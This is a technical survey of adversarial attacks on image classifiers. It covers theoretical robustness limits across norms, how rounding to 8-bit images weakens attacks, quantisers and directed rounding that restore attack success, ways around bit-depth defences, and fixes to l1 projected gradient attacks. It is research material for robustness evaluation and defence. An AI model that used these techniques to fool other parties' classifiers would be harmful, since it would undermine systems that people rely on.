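The single-feature classifier uses only one of the 150,528 features. It outputs one label for levels 0 to 127 and the other for levels 128 to 255. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move that feature by at most 8 levels, so an image in the lower class can be flipped only if the feature is at level 120 or above. That covers 8 of the 128 possible levels, or 6.25% of the class. The figure is the same for the upper class by symmetry. With a Manhattan budget of 0.51, the attacker can flip every image, because the feature never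 has to move more than 128 levels, a distance of about 0.502.

| Attacker's budget | Share of a class flipped: sum classifier | Share flipped: single-feature classifier |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, one level | Nearly 100% | 0.78% |
| l-infinity, 8 levels | Nearly 100% | 6.25% |
| l1, 0.51 | About 0.4% | 100% |
| l1, 12 | About 8.5% | 100% |

A tester using l-infinity would rate the single-feature classifier as robust and the sum classifier as very fragile, while a tester using l1 with a budget of 12 would rate them the other way round. Neither classifier recognises objects well, so a classifier can score high on robustness and still have a very poor decision rule.

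### A limit that applies to every classifier

Dai and Gifford ask how robust any image classifier could possibly be. They consider all images of n by n pixels with h channels per pixel and b bits per channel, with channel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. A classifier is any rule that assigns each of these images a label, and a class is the set of images that get the same label. They call a class "interesting" if it isn't empty and contains at most half of all possible images. At most one class can be larger than that, and it must contain a large share of the images that are meaningless static.

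A class is r-robust to perturbations of size d if at least a share r of its images keep their label under every perturbation of that size. The perturbed image must itself be a stored image. Dai and Gifford's main theorem holds for every classifier and every c > 0. No interesting class is 2e^(−2c²)-robust to perturbations whose p-norm is

$$\big(2+c\sqrt{h}\,n\big)^{1/\max(p,1)}$$

The formula for l0, the number of changed features, is the same as for l1. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, √h·n, the square root of the number of features, is about 388. Setting the robust share to 1% gives c ≈ 1.63 and a size of about 634. Changing the right 634 features, or 0.4% of the total, therefore moves more than 99% of the images in any interesting class into another class. Smaller pictures need fewer changes, but these make up a larger share of their features. For a CIFAR-10-sized picture, the number is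 about 92, or 3%.

The bound on Manhattan distance follows because no feature can change by more than 1. Changing 634 features therefore moves a picture by at most 634, while two random pictures of this size are about 50,000 apart.

### The proof by expansion

The proof treats the set of all images as a Hamming graph, a network in which two images are neighbours if they differ in exactly one feature, by any amount. The smallest number of steps between two images is then the number of features in which they differ.

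In a Hamming graph, a set of points grows quickly when one adds everything within a certain number of steps. Suppose a class contains at most half of all images, and let its robust core be the images that no k changes can move to another class. By this definition, everything within k steps of the core also belongs to the class. If k = c√n + 2, where n is the number of features, the enlarged core is more than ½e^(2c²) times as large as the core itself. The core must therefore make up less than 2e^(−2c²) of the class, because otherwise the enlarged core would be larger than the class that contains it.

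The square root comes from how the number of 1s varies among random pictures whose n features are each 0 or 1. That number is close to n/2, and typically deviates from it by about √n/2. A rule that splits the pictures at n/2 therefore leaves most of them within a few multiples of √n from the boundary. Dai and Gifford prove that no rule can do fundamentally better.

The sum classifier from the previous example shows that the bound is nearly as tight as possible. About 99% of its images are within a Manhattan distance of 290 of the threshold, and the general limit is 634. So the theorem overstates the best possible l1 robustness of a class by a factor of at most about 2.2 here.

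### Where bit depth comes in

The l0 and l1 bounds don't contain b, the number of bits per feature. Distance in the graph is the number of changed features, however far each one moves, so it doesn't matter whether a feature has 2 possible values or 256. More bits couldn't shrink the l1 bound much, because the sum classifier's robustness hardly depends on b.

For l2 and higher norms, bit depth matters. In a 1-bit image the smallest possible change to a feature is from 0 to 1. With 8 bits the attacker can move many features by 1/255 each, and l2 charges little for small changes because it squares them. Dai and Gifford's separate theorem for p ≥ 2 is that no interesting class is 2e^(−c²/2)-robust to perturbations of size

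$$\Big(c+\frac{2n\sqrt{h}}{2^b}\Big)^{2/p}$$

Its proof divides the continuous cube of possible images into small cubes, one for each stored image. It first moves from a stored image to a random point in that image's small cube. By an expansion property of the continuous cube, a point that belongs to another class is very likely to lie within an l2 distance of c from there. The proof moves to that point, then to the stored image whose small cube contains it. The fraction in the formula accounts for the first and last moves, which get shorter as the small cubes shrink.

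For a 224-by-224 colour picture and a robust share of 1%, the better of the two theorems gives these l2 limits:

| Bits per channel | Largest l2 distance that 1% of a class could withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Below about 25.2 |
| 6 | Below about 15.4 |
| 8 | Below about 6.3 |
| 16 | Below about 3.3 |

As the number of bits grows, the limit approaches 3.26 for pictures of any size. Two random 8-bit pictures of this size are typically about 159 apart in l2.

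The theorem guarantees that a perturbation at an l2 distance of 6.3 exists, but it doesn't specify how the perturbation spreads over the picture. That distance is enough to move every feature by about 4 levels or to switch 39 features from 0 to 1, so the l2 figure doesn't imply that the change is faint.

### Almost nothing about l-infinity

Dai and Gifford define p as a non-negative integer, so they have no theorem for l-infinity itself. As p grows, the exponents 1/p and 2/p go to zero, and both limits approach 1 from above because any positive number raised to a power near zero is close to 1. An l-infinity budget of 1 lets the attacker replace any image with any other, so this shows only that an attacker with complete freedom can change the label.

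No theorem about all classifiers can show that small l-infinity changes flip most images, because the single-feature classifier is a counterexample. Under an l-infinity budget of 8 levels, 93.75% of its images keep their label, whatever the image size. Flipping 99% of one of its classes takes a budget of at least 127 levels, about half the full range. Under l1, however, every classifier, including this one, has the weakness that Dai and Gifford describe.

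In *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*, the later ICLR version of the work, Dai and Gifford give the same growth rate for every p and again conclude that more bit depth reduces robustness.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Dai and Gifford's theorems involve no correct labels. The result of Tramèr and Boneh does, and it concerns classifiers that try to be right while facing both kinds of attacker. They use a statistical model from earlier research, in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the input has d + 1 features:

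- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, which is at least a half, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features is y·η plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

When d is large, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the weak features together can be strong evidence because their shifts add up while much of their noise cancels.

If d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, then η is 0.02. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. One that adds up the weak features gets a total with a mean of 200 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 100, so it is right about 97.7% of the time.

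An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.04, can shift every weak feature by 0.04 against the correct label. This moves the mean of their total from 200 to −200, and the weak-feature classifier is then right only 2.3% of the time. The same attacker can move the strong feature by only 0.04, which is far too little to take it from 1 to below 0. A Manhattan attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature completely but can change the total of the weak features by only 2. The strong-feature and weak-feature classifiers resemble the single-feature and sum classifiers, except that here both are accurate before any attack.

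Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't help. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for these budgets, every classifier has an average error of at least 50% under the two attacks, so none does better than a classifier that always outputs +1.

The proof, in the full version of *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compares two attacked inputs. The first has label +1, and the l-infinity attacker shifts its weak features so that they point to −1 while the strong feature still points to +1. The second has label −1, and the Manhattan attacker reverses its strong feature so that it points to +1 while the weak ones still point to −1. The two attacked inputs have the same distribution but opposite correct labels. A classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to 1. In the numerical example, the strong-feature classifier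 has 95% accuracy under the l-infinity attack and 5% under the Manhattan attack, and the weak-feature classifier has 2.3% and 97.7%. These figures are for the two attacks in the proof, and accuracy under the best possible attacks would be no higher.

Tramèr and Boneh extend the argument to other dual pairs. Reversing all the weak features in the example takes a perturbation with an l1 size of 400, an l2 size of 4 and an l-infinity size of 0.04. As d grows with α fixed, the l1 size increases, the l2 size stays the same and the l-infinity size shrinks. Whether a feature counts as "robust" therefore depends on the distance.

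This result depends heavily on the budgets, each of which is just large enough to reverse one kind of evidence. If the l-infinity budget were η/2 instead of 2η, the mean of the weak features' total would fall only to 100. The weak-feature classifier would then be correct about 84% of the time against the l-infinity attacker and almost 98% of the time against the Manhattan attacker. Tramèr and Boneh identify other settings in which a classifier can resist both attackers, but it has to be non-linear, and it still fails against an attacker who may mix the two kinds of perturbation.

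For a linear score, an attacker gains nothing by mixing the two kinds of perturbation. Using half of each budget moves the score by at most the average of the two separate maxima, which can't exceed the larger one.

### Weak evidence below one level

The precision argument holds only when the classes are well separated, because a signal much smaller than one level can still carry information if it is spread over enough varying features. The weak features are an example.

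Suppose each of the 150,528 features of a large picture varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, or 51 levels, and the class shifts each feature's average up or down by 0.001, about a quarter of a level. Rounding preserves this shift on average, just as it preserves a change made before the camera records a picture. A classifier that adds up the stored features identifies the class about 97% of the time. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of one level can make this classifier fail, because reversing the shift takes only about half a level per feature on average.

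Requiring l-infinity robustness at one level means giving up this evidence. Whether that is acceptable depends on the problem, which can't be determined mathematically. It seems a good trade for photographs of animals, because nobody thinks a quarter of a level determines whether something is a cat, but it would be a bad one in a measurement problem where the faint signal is the thing of interest.

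### From toy models to trained networks

Tramèr and Boneh warn that their data are much simpler than real data and are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest only that networks may be vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that resemble the weak features. Testing this hypothesis requires trained networks, because it concerns what networks learn in training. Their training experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also produced a trade-off between the distances.

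*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives some independent support for the mathematical side of the trade-off. It proves that robustness under one norm conflicts with robustness under another for some data sets that lie on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space. The proof does not establish whether the same is true of photographs.

The obstacle for Dai and Gifford's theorems is that they give every possible image equal weight, and nearly every possible image is static. A theorem about 99% of a class can be true even if every photograph in that class belongs to the remaining 1%. Similar results with other assumptions about the data have a related problem. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* derives a limit that depends on the maximum density of each class, which measures how tightly its images cluster, according to the authors' summary on the University of Maryland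 website. According to *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020), the inevitability result requires that density to be small compared with an even spread over all images. If photographs of cats are concentrated in a tiny part of the space, the density there is very high and the result may not apply.

Even where Dai and Gifford's limit applies, the perturbation may change what the picture shows. They point out that the limit also covers people, since a person who labels images on a monitor is a classifier. Their example is a line drawing of a parachute laid over another picture, which changes few pixels and is small in l0 and l1, but anyone can see the parachute. A classifier that changes its answer in such a case may be correct, and the theorem does not distinguish this from an ordinary adversarial example.

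The linear calculation applies most directly to trained networks. Mądry and colleagues observe in their lecture notes that networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, are piecewise linear. Within one piece, the dual-norm formulas are exact when the gradient of an output replaces the weights. A ball of 8 levels may cross many pieces, in which case the formulas give only an estimate.

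None of this proves that a network must be fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with at least one hidden layer and enough units can represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still separates the classes, which a linear classifier can't do. The theorem that guarantees such a function exists doesn't establish whether training will find it.

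## Experiments on rounding adversarial images to 8 bits

Most attacks on trained networks search over real numbers, so their results usually have to be rounded before they can be saved as 8-bit files. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner presented attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They ignored the 8-bit grid during the search and rounded every feature to the nearest level at the end. They wrote that rounding "will slightly degrade the quality of the adversarial example". If rounding undid an attack, they changed one pixel value at a time until the network misclassified the image again. This never failed, and their published success rates count only valid 8-bit images.

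"Slightly" describes some of their results much better than others. They observed that rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method at an ε of 0.1, which is more than 25 levels. But their own l-infinity attack on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, needed an average budget of only 0.004, or about one level, to produce a wrong label. They report that changing the lowest bit of each pixel was enough. This change moves a feature up one level if its value is even and down one if it is odd.

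In one passage they claim that changing the lowest bit is enough to produce any label the attacker wants, but their averages don't quite support that. The attack needed a change of 0.006 on average for a typical chosen label and 0.01 for the least likely one, or about 1.5 and 2.5 levels, so the lowest bit can't have been enough for every image.

Their l2 attack on the same network needed an average distance of 0.32. Changing about 6,660 of an Inception v3 input's 268,203 features by one level each gives that distance. If the change were spread evenly over all the features, each would change by 0.16 of a level, and rounding would erase it. Bu and colleagues trace the word "slightly" to experiments on MNIST, where even the easiest l-infinity attacks needed an average distance of 0.13, or 33 levels.

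### Attacks that don't produce images

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, reviewed 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer-vision conferences held in 2019. In 88% of them, the attack produced an array of real numbers and not an image. Only three papers clearly worked with 8-bit values, and two of those were about physical attacks, with printed patches or patterns on a screen. The third introduced an attack called DDN, which can round the image after every step, but it compared DDN with attacks that didn't have to round.

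The usual justification for not rounding adversarial images is that the attacker knows everything about the network and can therefore feed it any numbers. The report on a 2017 attack-and-defence competition makes this argument explicitly. Bonnet and colleagues reply that attackers can do this to their own copy of the network, but the classifier they want to fool belongs to someone else and takes image files as input. They also ask why an attacker who can inject arbitrary numbers should be limited to values between 0 and 1. Such an attacker would be exploiting a weakness in the software that loads the image. Bonnet and colleagues add that a defender could block most published attacks by checking that every pixel has a valid 8-bit value.

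This is convincing for a service that accepts ordinary uploads, but it depends on the file format. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, point out that PNG files can also hold 16 bits per value and TIFF files can hold floating-point numbers. A service that kept all 16 bits would let the attacker change each value in steps 257 times finer than 8 bits allow.

### How much survives rounding

Bonnet and colleagues model the perturbation as a random direction of fixed Euclidean length in a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels. If the perturbation is large, the rounding errors behave like independent noise spread evenly between minus half a level and plus half a level. The mean square of that noise is 1/12, so rounding makes the perturbation longer on average:

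$$\mathbb{E}[D^2]=\rho^2+\frac{n}{12}$$

Here n is the number of features, ρ is the length before rounding and D is the length afterwards, both in levels.

The formula fails for small perturbations, because most features have moved by less than half a level and rounding returns them to their original values. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that rounding shortens the perturbation when ρ²/n, the mean squared change per feature, is below 0.08, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.28 of a level.

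The table uses the same model and treats each feature's change as normally distributed, which is accurate with this many features. The last column shows results for a linear score attacked with a perturbation proportional to its weights.

| Typical change per feature, in levels | Features still changed after rounding | Mean squared change, before and after | Effect on the score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
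| 0.1 | Almost none | 0.01, 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.04, 0.01 | 18% |
| 0.28 | 7.4% | 0.08, 0.07 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.25, 0.33 | 99% |
| 1 | 62% | 1.00, 1.08 | 100% |

Rounding goes from barely weakening an attack to defeating it over a narrow range of perturbation sizes. When the typical change to a feature is half a level, rounding restores two thirds of the features to their old values but leaves nearly all of the attack's effect, because the changes that survive are the largest ones. At a fifth of a level, rounding removes more than four fifths of the effect. An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation stops as soon as it crosses the boundary between two labels, so losing a few per cent of its effect may restore the correct label.

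The fast gradient sign method has an even sharper cut-off at half a level, since it moves every feature by the same ε. Just above the cut-off, rounding makes the perturbation much larger. For example, it turns an ε of 0.6 into 1, which nearly triples the mean squared change. When Bonnet and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, a standard image network, the rounded attack failed for every ε below 0.5 and succeeded on almost all images for ε above 0.5.

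### Choosing which way to round

Ordinary rounding picks the nearest level without regard to what the network does with it. Bonnet and colleagues designed a quantiser, a procedure for converting the real numbers to whole levels, that considers both the level above and the level below for every feature. It runs after any attack and works as follows:

1. Take the attack's real-valued output and compute the gradient of a loss there. This loss is the network's probability for the true class minus its probability for the rival class that the attack was approaching. If it is negative, the network errs.
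2. For each feature, find which of the two neighbouring levels is closer to the original image and which one should lower the loss. If they are the same level, choose it.
3. For the remaining features, start with the level closer to the original. Calculate the price of switching to the other one, which is the increase in squared distortion divided by the expected fall in the loss.
4. Sort these features by price. Then use a binary search, running the real network each time, to find how many of the cheapest switches it takes to make the network err.

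In symbols, the quantiser minimises the following sum for each feature separately:

$$(u+q)^2+\lambda\,g\,q$$

The attack changes the feature by u, rounding changes it by a further q, and g is the gradient for that feature. The number λ sets how much distortion the attacker will accept for a lower loss, and the binary search finds the smallest λ that works.

Suppose the attack raised one feature by 0.3 of a level and another by 1.3 levels, and raising either would lower the loss at the same rate. Rounding the first change up to 1 level instead of down to 0 adds 1 to the squared distortion. Rounding the second up to 2 levels instead of down to 1 adds 3. The quantiser therefore rounds up the first feature before the second, although ordinary rounding would round both down.

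The search needs to run the network at most 18 times per ImageNet picture. Without the linear approximation to the loss, it would have to consider nearly 2 to the power of 268,203 combinations.

Bonnet and colleagues tested the quantiser on 1,000 ImageNet images from the 2017 competition. They attacked ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and a version of ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an l2 attack. The three networks classified 84.1%, 92.7% and 69.1% of the unperturbed images correctly.

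Against ResNet-18, ordinary rounding ruined all four attacks tested: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, projected gradient descent under l2, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The quantiser restored nearly all of their success. The gradient-sign attack improved by 10 percentage points at a typical change of 0.4 of a level, while the other three became slightly weaker. Against ResNet-50, the unrounded gradient-sign attack needed an ε above one level to fool the network 90% of the time, but with the quantiser a typical change of half a level was enough.

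Rounding can improve an attack because the quantiser computes a fresh gradient and rounds each feature separately, which is in effect a second attack step. The comparison shows that the 8-bit grid is no serious obstacle to an attacker with access to gradients, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rounding on the original attack.

### Success rates before and after saving

In the journal version of their study, Bu and colleagues conclude that rounding can affect 29 of the 35 published methods they analysed. Twenty-three methods have no user setting that would easily avoid the problem. They then ran 20 publicly available tools with default settings and counted each tool's successful attacks before and after converting the results to stored images. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, eight lost more than half and six lost more than 70%.

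These are some of their ImageNet results:

| Tool | How it searches | Success with real numbers | Success after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | Smallest l2 change, using gradients | 100% | 10% |
| Bandits | Gradients estimated from the network's outputs | 94% | 11% |
| DeepFool | Short steps to the estimated boundary | 100% | 23% |
| DBA | Small steps from another image towards the original | 100% | 28% |
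| L-BFGS | Small l2 change, as in Szegedy and colleagues | 100% | 77% |
| GenAttack | Genetic algorithm | 100% | 91% |
| BIM | Repeated gradient-sign steps | 100% | 100% |
| JSMA | Large changes to a few features | 96% | 96% |

Bu and colleagues warn against using the ImageNet figures to rank the tools, because the figures come from only 100 pictures and the tools attacked different networks. Comparing each tool's results before and after conversion is more reliable, since only the conversion differs.

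BIM changes pixels in steps of whole levels and loses none of its successes when the images are converted to 8 bits. Foolbox, a popular attack library, has a version of BIM that adds a final binary search between the original and the attacked image to find the exact point where the label changes. In a side experiment with this search switched on, 90% of the successes disappeared after conversion. The search leaves the image so close to the point where the label changes that rounding can change the label back.

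The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack drops to 10% here, although they reported 100% for valid images, because the tool ran without their step that repairs the rounded image one pixel at a time. When Bu and colleagues tested the attack with this step on MNIST, far more of its successes survived rounding, and the distortions were no larger.

Bu and colleagues also tried a simple version of directed rounding, in which the gradient alone determines whether a feature is rounded up or down. Success after conversion rose from 10% to 82% for C&W and from 77% to 97% for L-BFGS, but only from 23% to 36% for DeepFool. However, the mean squared change became 1.9 times as large on average.

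Zhu and colleagues tested the same idea on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. After ordinary rounding, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 25% to 34% of the images, depending on the network, while projected gradient descent succeeded on about 96%. Rounding directed by the gradient raised the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack to between 93% and 97%. When the attack still failed on an image, a second step changed the most influential features by another level, which raised the success rate to between 95% and 98%.

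Although truncation, which drops the fraction, is cruder than rounding, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded far more often under it, at a rate of 75% to 82%. This is probably because truncation removes small increases but enlarges small decreases to a whole level, so about half of the perturbation disappears while the other half grows and still points in the harmful direction. Always rounding up gives almost the same success rates, as expected from the symmetry. If half the features end up a full level away, the typical change is 0.71 of a level, so the attack still works because the perturbation has become larger.

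The rounding method mattered much less when Zhu and colleagues made an image against one network and used it to fool another. In those tests, their directed rounding added only about one percentage point on average.

### Ordinary and robust networks

How much rounding matters depends on how far an attacker has to move the image in the first place. Bonnet and colleagues show four photographs that they attacked on both versions of ResNet-50 with projected gradient descent. They chose some of the worst cases, where the perturbation against the robust network is plainly visible. The figures are typical changes per feature, in levels:

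| Photograph | Ordinary network: rounded | Ordinary network: quantiser | Robust network: rounded | Robust network: quantiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 0.23 | 0.32 | 7.16 | 6.91 |
| Baseball | 0.31 | 0.51 | 9.84 | 9.68 |
| Zebra | 0.33 | 0.42 | 9.09 | 8.79 |
| School bus | 0.33 | 0.45 | 12.06 | 11.82 |

On the ordinary network, rounding restored the correct labels of all four pictures. To fool that network again, the quantiser needed typical changes 27% to 65% larger than those in the rounded pictures. On the robust network, the quantiser succeeded with typical changes 2% to 4% smaller than those in the rounded pictures.

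Rounding nevertheless undid the attack on the robust network for three of the four photographs, all but the zebra. The attack had looked for the smallest perturbation that worked, so it stopped almost exactly on the boundary, where any disturbance can change the label. For a linear score, an l2 attack with a typical change of 7.16 levels moves the score more than 12,000 times as far as random rounding errors typically would, so an attack that goes very slightly past the boundary will survive rounding.

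The ordinary network is different because its rounding errors aren't random. The attack typically changes a feature by 0.3 of a level, so most rounding errors cancel the change. The attacker has to enlarge the perturbation substantially or choose the direction of rounding, because going slightly past the boundary doesn't help.

Most robustness tests fix a budget and let the attack maximize the loss within it, so nothing makes the attack stop at the decision boundary. With a budget of 8 levels, rounding should therefore matter little.

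Ignoring the grid is the cautious choice when testing a defence. Every stored image in the ball is also a point of the continuous ball, so a perfect search over real numbers would find every failure that a search over files could. It may also find failures that no file can cause, which makes the classifier look worse than it is. Those extra failures would overstate an attack's success, so someone claiming that an attack works should save the image first. Bu and colleagues recommend measuring success on stored images for this reason. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) do so in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. Their attack changes how confident a model appears in its answer to a question about a picture, without changing the answer, and they save each attacked image in 8 bits before checking that the answer is still the same.

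### A few large changes or many small ones

Rounding to 8 bits erases a perturbation spread thinly over every feature, but not one with the same Manhattan norm concentrated on a few. Attacks that change only a few features should therefore lose less when their results are saved as 8-bit images.

The experiments fit this, though the evidence is thin. In tests by Bu and colleagues, rounding undid none of the successes of JSMA, which changes a few features by large amounts. The same was true of SafeCV, which moves pixels only to their minimum or maximum values and which they tested on 100 MNIST digits. Both tools end on whole levels by design, so the results don't separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of using whole levels.

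An attack that minimises the Manhattan distance over real numbers would be a better test. Bu and colleagues analyse one, EAD, on paper and list it among the methods that rounding can affect, but it isn't one of the 20 tools they ran. Such an attack may combine a few large changes with many small ones. How much rounding weakens it would then depend on whether it needed the small changes to cross the decision boundary.

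If an l-infinity budget is a whole number of levels, rounding can't take an image out of the ball, because a change of at most 8 levels, for example, rounds to a change of at most 8. Rounding can take an image out of a Manhattan ball. With pixel values scaled to [0, 1], raising every feature of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.6 of a level moves it a Manhattan distance of 7.2, but the rounded picture is 12.05 away from the original. An attacker with a Manhattan budget of 8 would have to check the distance again after saving.

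Even with an l-infinity budget, rounding can undo some successful attacks if the budget falls between 8-bit levels. The common MNIST budget of 0.3, for example, is 76.5 levels. In tests by Bu and colleagues, rounding undid 0.03% of the fast gradient sign method's successes at that budget and none at 76/255.

### Searching only among stored images

An attack can also avoid the rounding problem by changing pixels only by whole levels. Bu and colleagues built such an attack for attackers who see only the probabilities that a classifier outputs. It queries the classifier with random whole-level perturbations inside an l-infinity ball and sorts them into a good and a bad group by how close each one comes to changing the label. For a random selection of features, it then narrows the range of allowed values around a good perturbation, away from the side where most of the bad ones lie, and draws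 new candidates from the smaller range. In their example, with a budget of 20 levels, the classifier labelled a picture of a flamingo as a "hook" after 388 rounds. They report success rates close to 100% on MNIST and ImageNet.

The l-infinity ball simplifies this search because each feature has its own range of up to 41 values at a budget of 20 levels. Under a Manhattan budget, the features share one limit, so the algorithm would also have to check the total change. Bu and colleagues think they could adapt the method to l0 or l2 but leave that to later work.

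For attackers who do have gradients, Bonnet and colleagues compared three ways of fitting DDN to the 8-bit grid. DDN enlarges its l2 budget after each failure and reduces it after each success. The original version uses ordinary rounding at every step, which disturbs that adjustment, and it performed worst. Running DDN on real numbers and applying the quantiser once at the end did better. The best version applied the quantiser at every step, set to match the distance DDN had planned, so that later steps could correct for the rounding.

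### Coarser rounding as a defence

If rounding to 8 bits can undo an attack, a defender might try rounding to fewer. *Feature Squeezing* proposed this in 2017. The method reduces the number of bits per feature and flags a picture if the network's output on the reduced version differs too much from its output on the original. The paper reported high detection rates against attacks that did not take the defence into account. Randomised discretisation adds noise before reducing the picture to a few colours, which makes the result harder for an attacker to predict. Attackers who knew about such a step have generally got around it by including it, or a smooth approximation to it, in their search.

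An attacker who knows where the rounding thresholds are can make an attack survive rounding to a 4-bit grid. With a budget of 8 levels, the attacker can push nearly half the features of a typical picture over a threshold in the harmful direction, and after rounding each of those features changes by 17 levels instead of 8. Rounding erases the rest of the perturbation, but the attacker doesn't need it.

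## Attacks and training under different distances

Adversarial training and robustness tests both need an attack that finds the worst perturbation in a ball, or something close to it. When the attacker can compute the network's gradients, the usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats two operations:

$$u=x_t+\eta\,s(\nabla L(x_t)) \qquad x_{t+1}=P(u)$$

Here x_t is the image after t steps, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The function s turns the gradient into a direction, and η sets the length of the step. The projection P returns the allowed image nearest to u in straight-line distance. Both s and P depend on the ball. They are simple for l-infinity, but for years researchers got them slightly wrong for the Manhattan distance.

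### Stepping and clipping in the cube

For l-infinity, s keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every step is a small version of the fast gradient sign method. The projection then clips each feature twice, first to within ε of its original value and then to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a feature starts at 0.98, ε is 8/255 (about 0.031) and the attack pushes the feature to 1.02. The first clip brings it back to 1.011 and the second to 1. Both limits apply to each feature separately, so clipping to one and then the other gives exactly the nearest allowed image.

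The step size limits how much of the cube an attack can search. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against attacks that took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of ε = 0.3. Those steps can change a pixel by at most 0.4, but the cube is 0.6 wide, so an attack that starts at a random point near one side can't reach the other. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, used steps of 2ε/40 for random starts, which lets every pixel reach every allowed value.

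### Why the l1 attack lost part of its budget

The steepest l1 step changes only one feature, so an attack with 100 steps can change at most 100 features. Tramèr and Boneh found this attack very inefficient and replaced it with SLIDE (Sparse l1 Descent). Each SLIDE step moves the features with the largest gradient components, usually the top 1%, or 31 features of a CIFAR-10 picture, all by the same amount. It skips any feature already at 0 or 1 that the step would push outside that range.

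To project onto the l1 ball, the attack reduces the size of every change by the same amount and cancels any change smaller than that amount. It chooses the amount so that the remaining changes add up to the budget. SLIDE then clipped the features to the range from 0 to 1. Each operation is correct alone, but together they waste budget, as this example with three features and a budget of 1 shows:

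| Original value | Proposed change | After l1 projection | After clipping | Exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0.2 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.65 |
| 0.2 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Total | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The l1 projection gives 0.6 of the budget to the first feature, which can change by only 0.1. Clipping then discards the other 0.5 without redistributing it to the two remaining features. The exact projection accounts for the limits from the start and uses the whole budget.

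Croce and Hein (2021) prove in *Mind the Box* that the exact projection always ends at least as far from the original as the shortcut does, and strictly farther under fairly weak conditions. The exact projection takes essentially no longer to compute. In their simulations, the shortcut landed far inside the ball when a step changed fewer than 50 features, while the exact projection stayed on the surface. SLIDE changes 31 features per step, so it couldn't easily reach large parts of the region it was supposed to search.

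The limits also change the steepest step. With a budget of 12, the best linear step moves the feature with the largest gradient component to 0 or 1, then the next one, and so on until the budget runs out. If the original values are random, a feature can move by 0.5 on average, and Croce and Hein calculate that the step changes about 25 features. Tramèr and Boneh designed SLIDE to change several features at once for speed, and this result partly justifies that choice.

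Croce and Hein's attack, l1-APGD, uses the exact projection and adjusts how many features it changes as it runs. It starts by changing a fifth of them, then changes fewer, depending on how many the best perturbation so far has changed. A stronger version spends the first 30% of its steps in a ball three times the permitted size, the next 30% in one twice the permitted size, and the rest in the permitted ball. The most harmful points probably lie on the ball's edges and faces, which are hard to find directly, so the attack uses the larger balls to reach a good starting point.

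### How far the measured scores fell

Croce and Hein combined their attack with two others into an l1 version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning for each network. They ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a Manhattan budget of 12. The reported robust accuracies of two networks by Maini, Wong and Kolter, trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity together, fell from 54.0% and 53.0% to 46.8% and 46.5%. The accuracy of a network by Xu and Yang, trained for l-infinity, fell from 59.63% to 7.6%. The largest drop was from 81.18% to 15.1%, for a method by Kim, Tack and Hwang, although Croce and Hein had to retrain that network because the original wasn't available.

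The faulty projection explains only part of these drops. An older attack, B&B, run with ten restarts, already reduced the second Maini network to 47.7%. Even SLIDE reduced the Xu and Yang network to 13.9%, so the original tests of that network must have been weak for other reasons. But with the same attack settings, the exact projection helped in almost all the comparisons that Croce and Hein plotted.

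The weakness did more damage in training. Maini and colleagues had found that a network trained only on l1 attacks kept less than 8% robust accuracy at a budget of 12. Croce and Hein saw the same kind of collapse when they trained with ten steps of SLIDE. The network still resisted SLIDE, but after about 4,000 training steps its accuracy under l1-APGD dropped close to zero. Making SLIDE change 5% of the features instead of 1% prevented the collapse, but left robust accuracy at around 50%. Training with l1-APGD gave about 60%, the best l1 result at the time. Croce and Hein suggest, but haven't directly tested, that SLIDE's perturbations all change a similar number of features, so the network learns to resist only that pattern.

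Apart from storage and eyesight, one practical reason to prefer l-infinity is that the obvious projection is correct for it but not for l1. An l1 score from before 2021 may therefore be too high, by several points or even by 50.

### Giving both attackers the same budget

To compare attacks under different distances, researchers have to choose which l1 budget corresponds to which l-infinity budget. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) sets each budget to the size, under that distance, of a perturbation that changes every feature by ε. If the l-infinity attacker may change each of d features by up to ε, the l1 attacker gets a total of εd and the l2 attacker gets ε√d.

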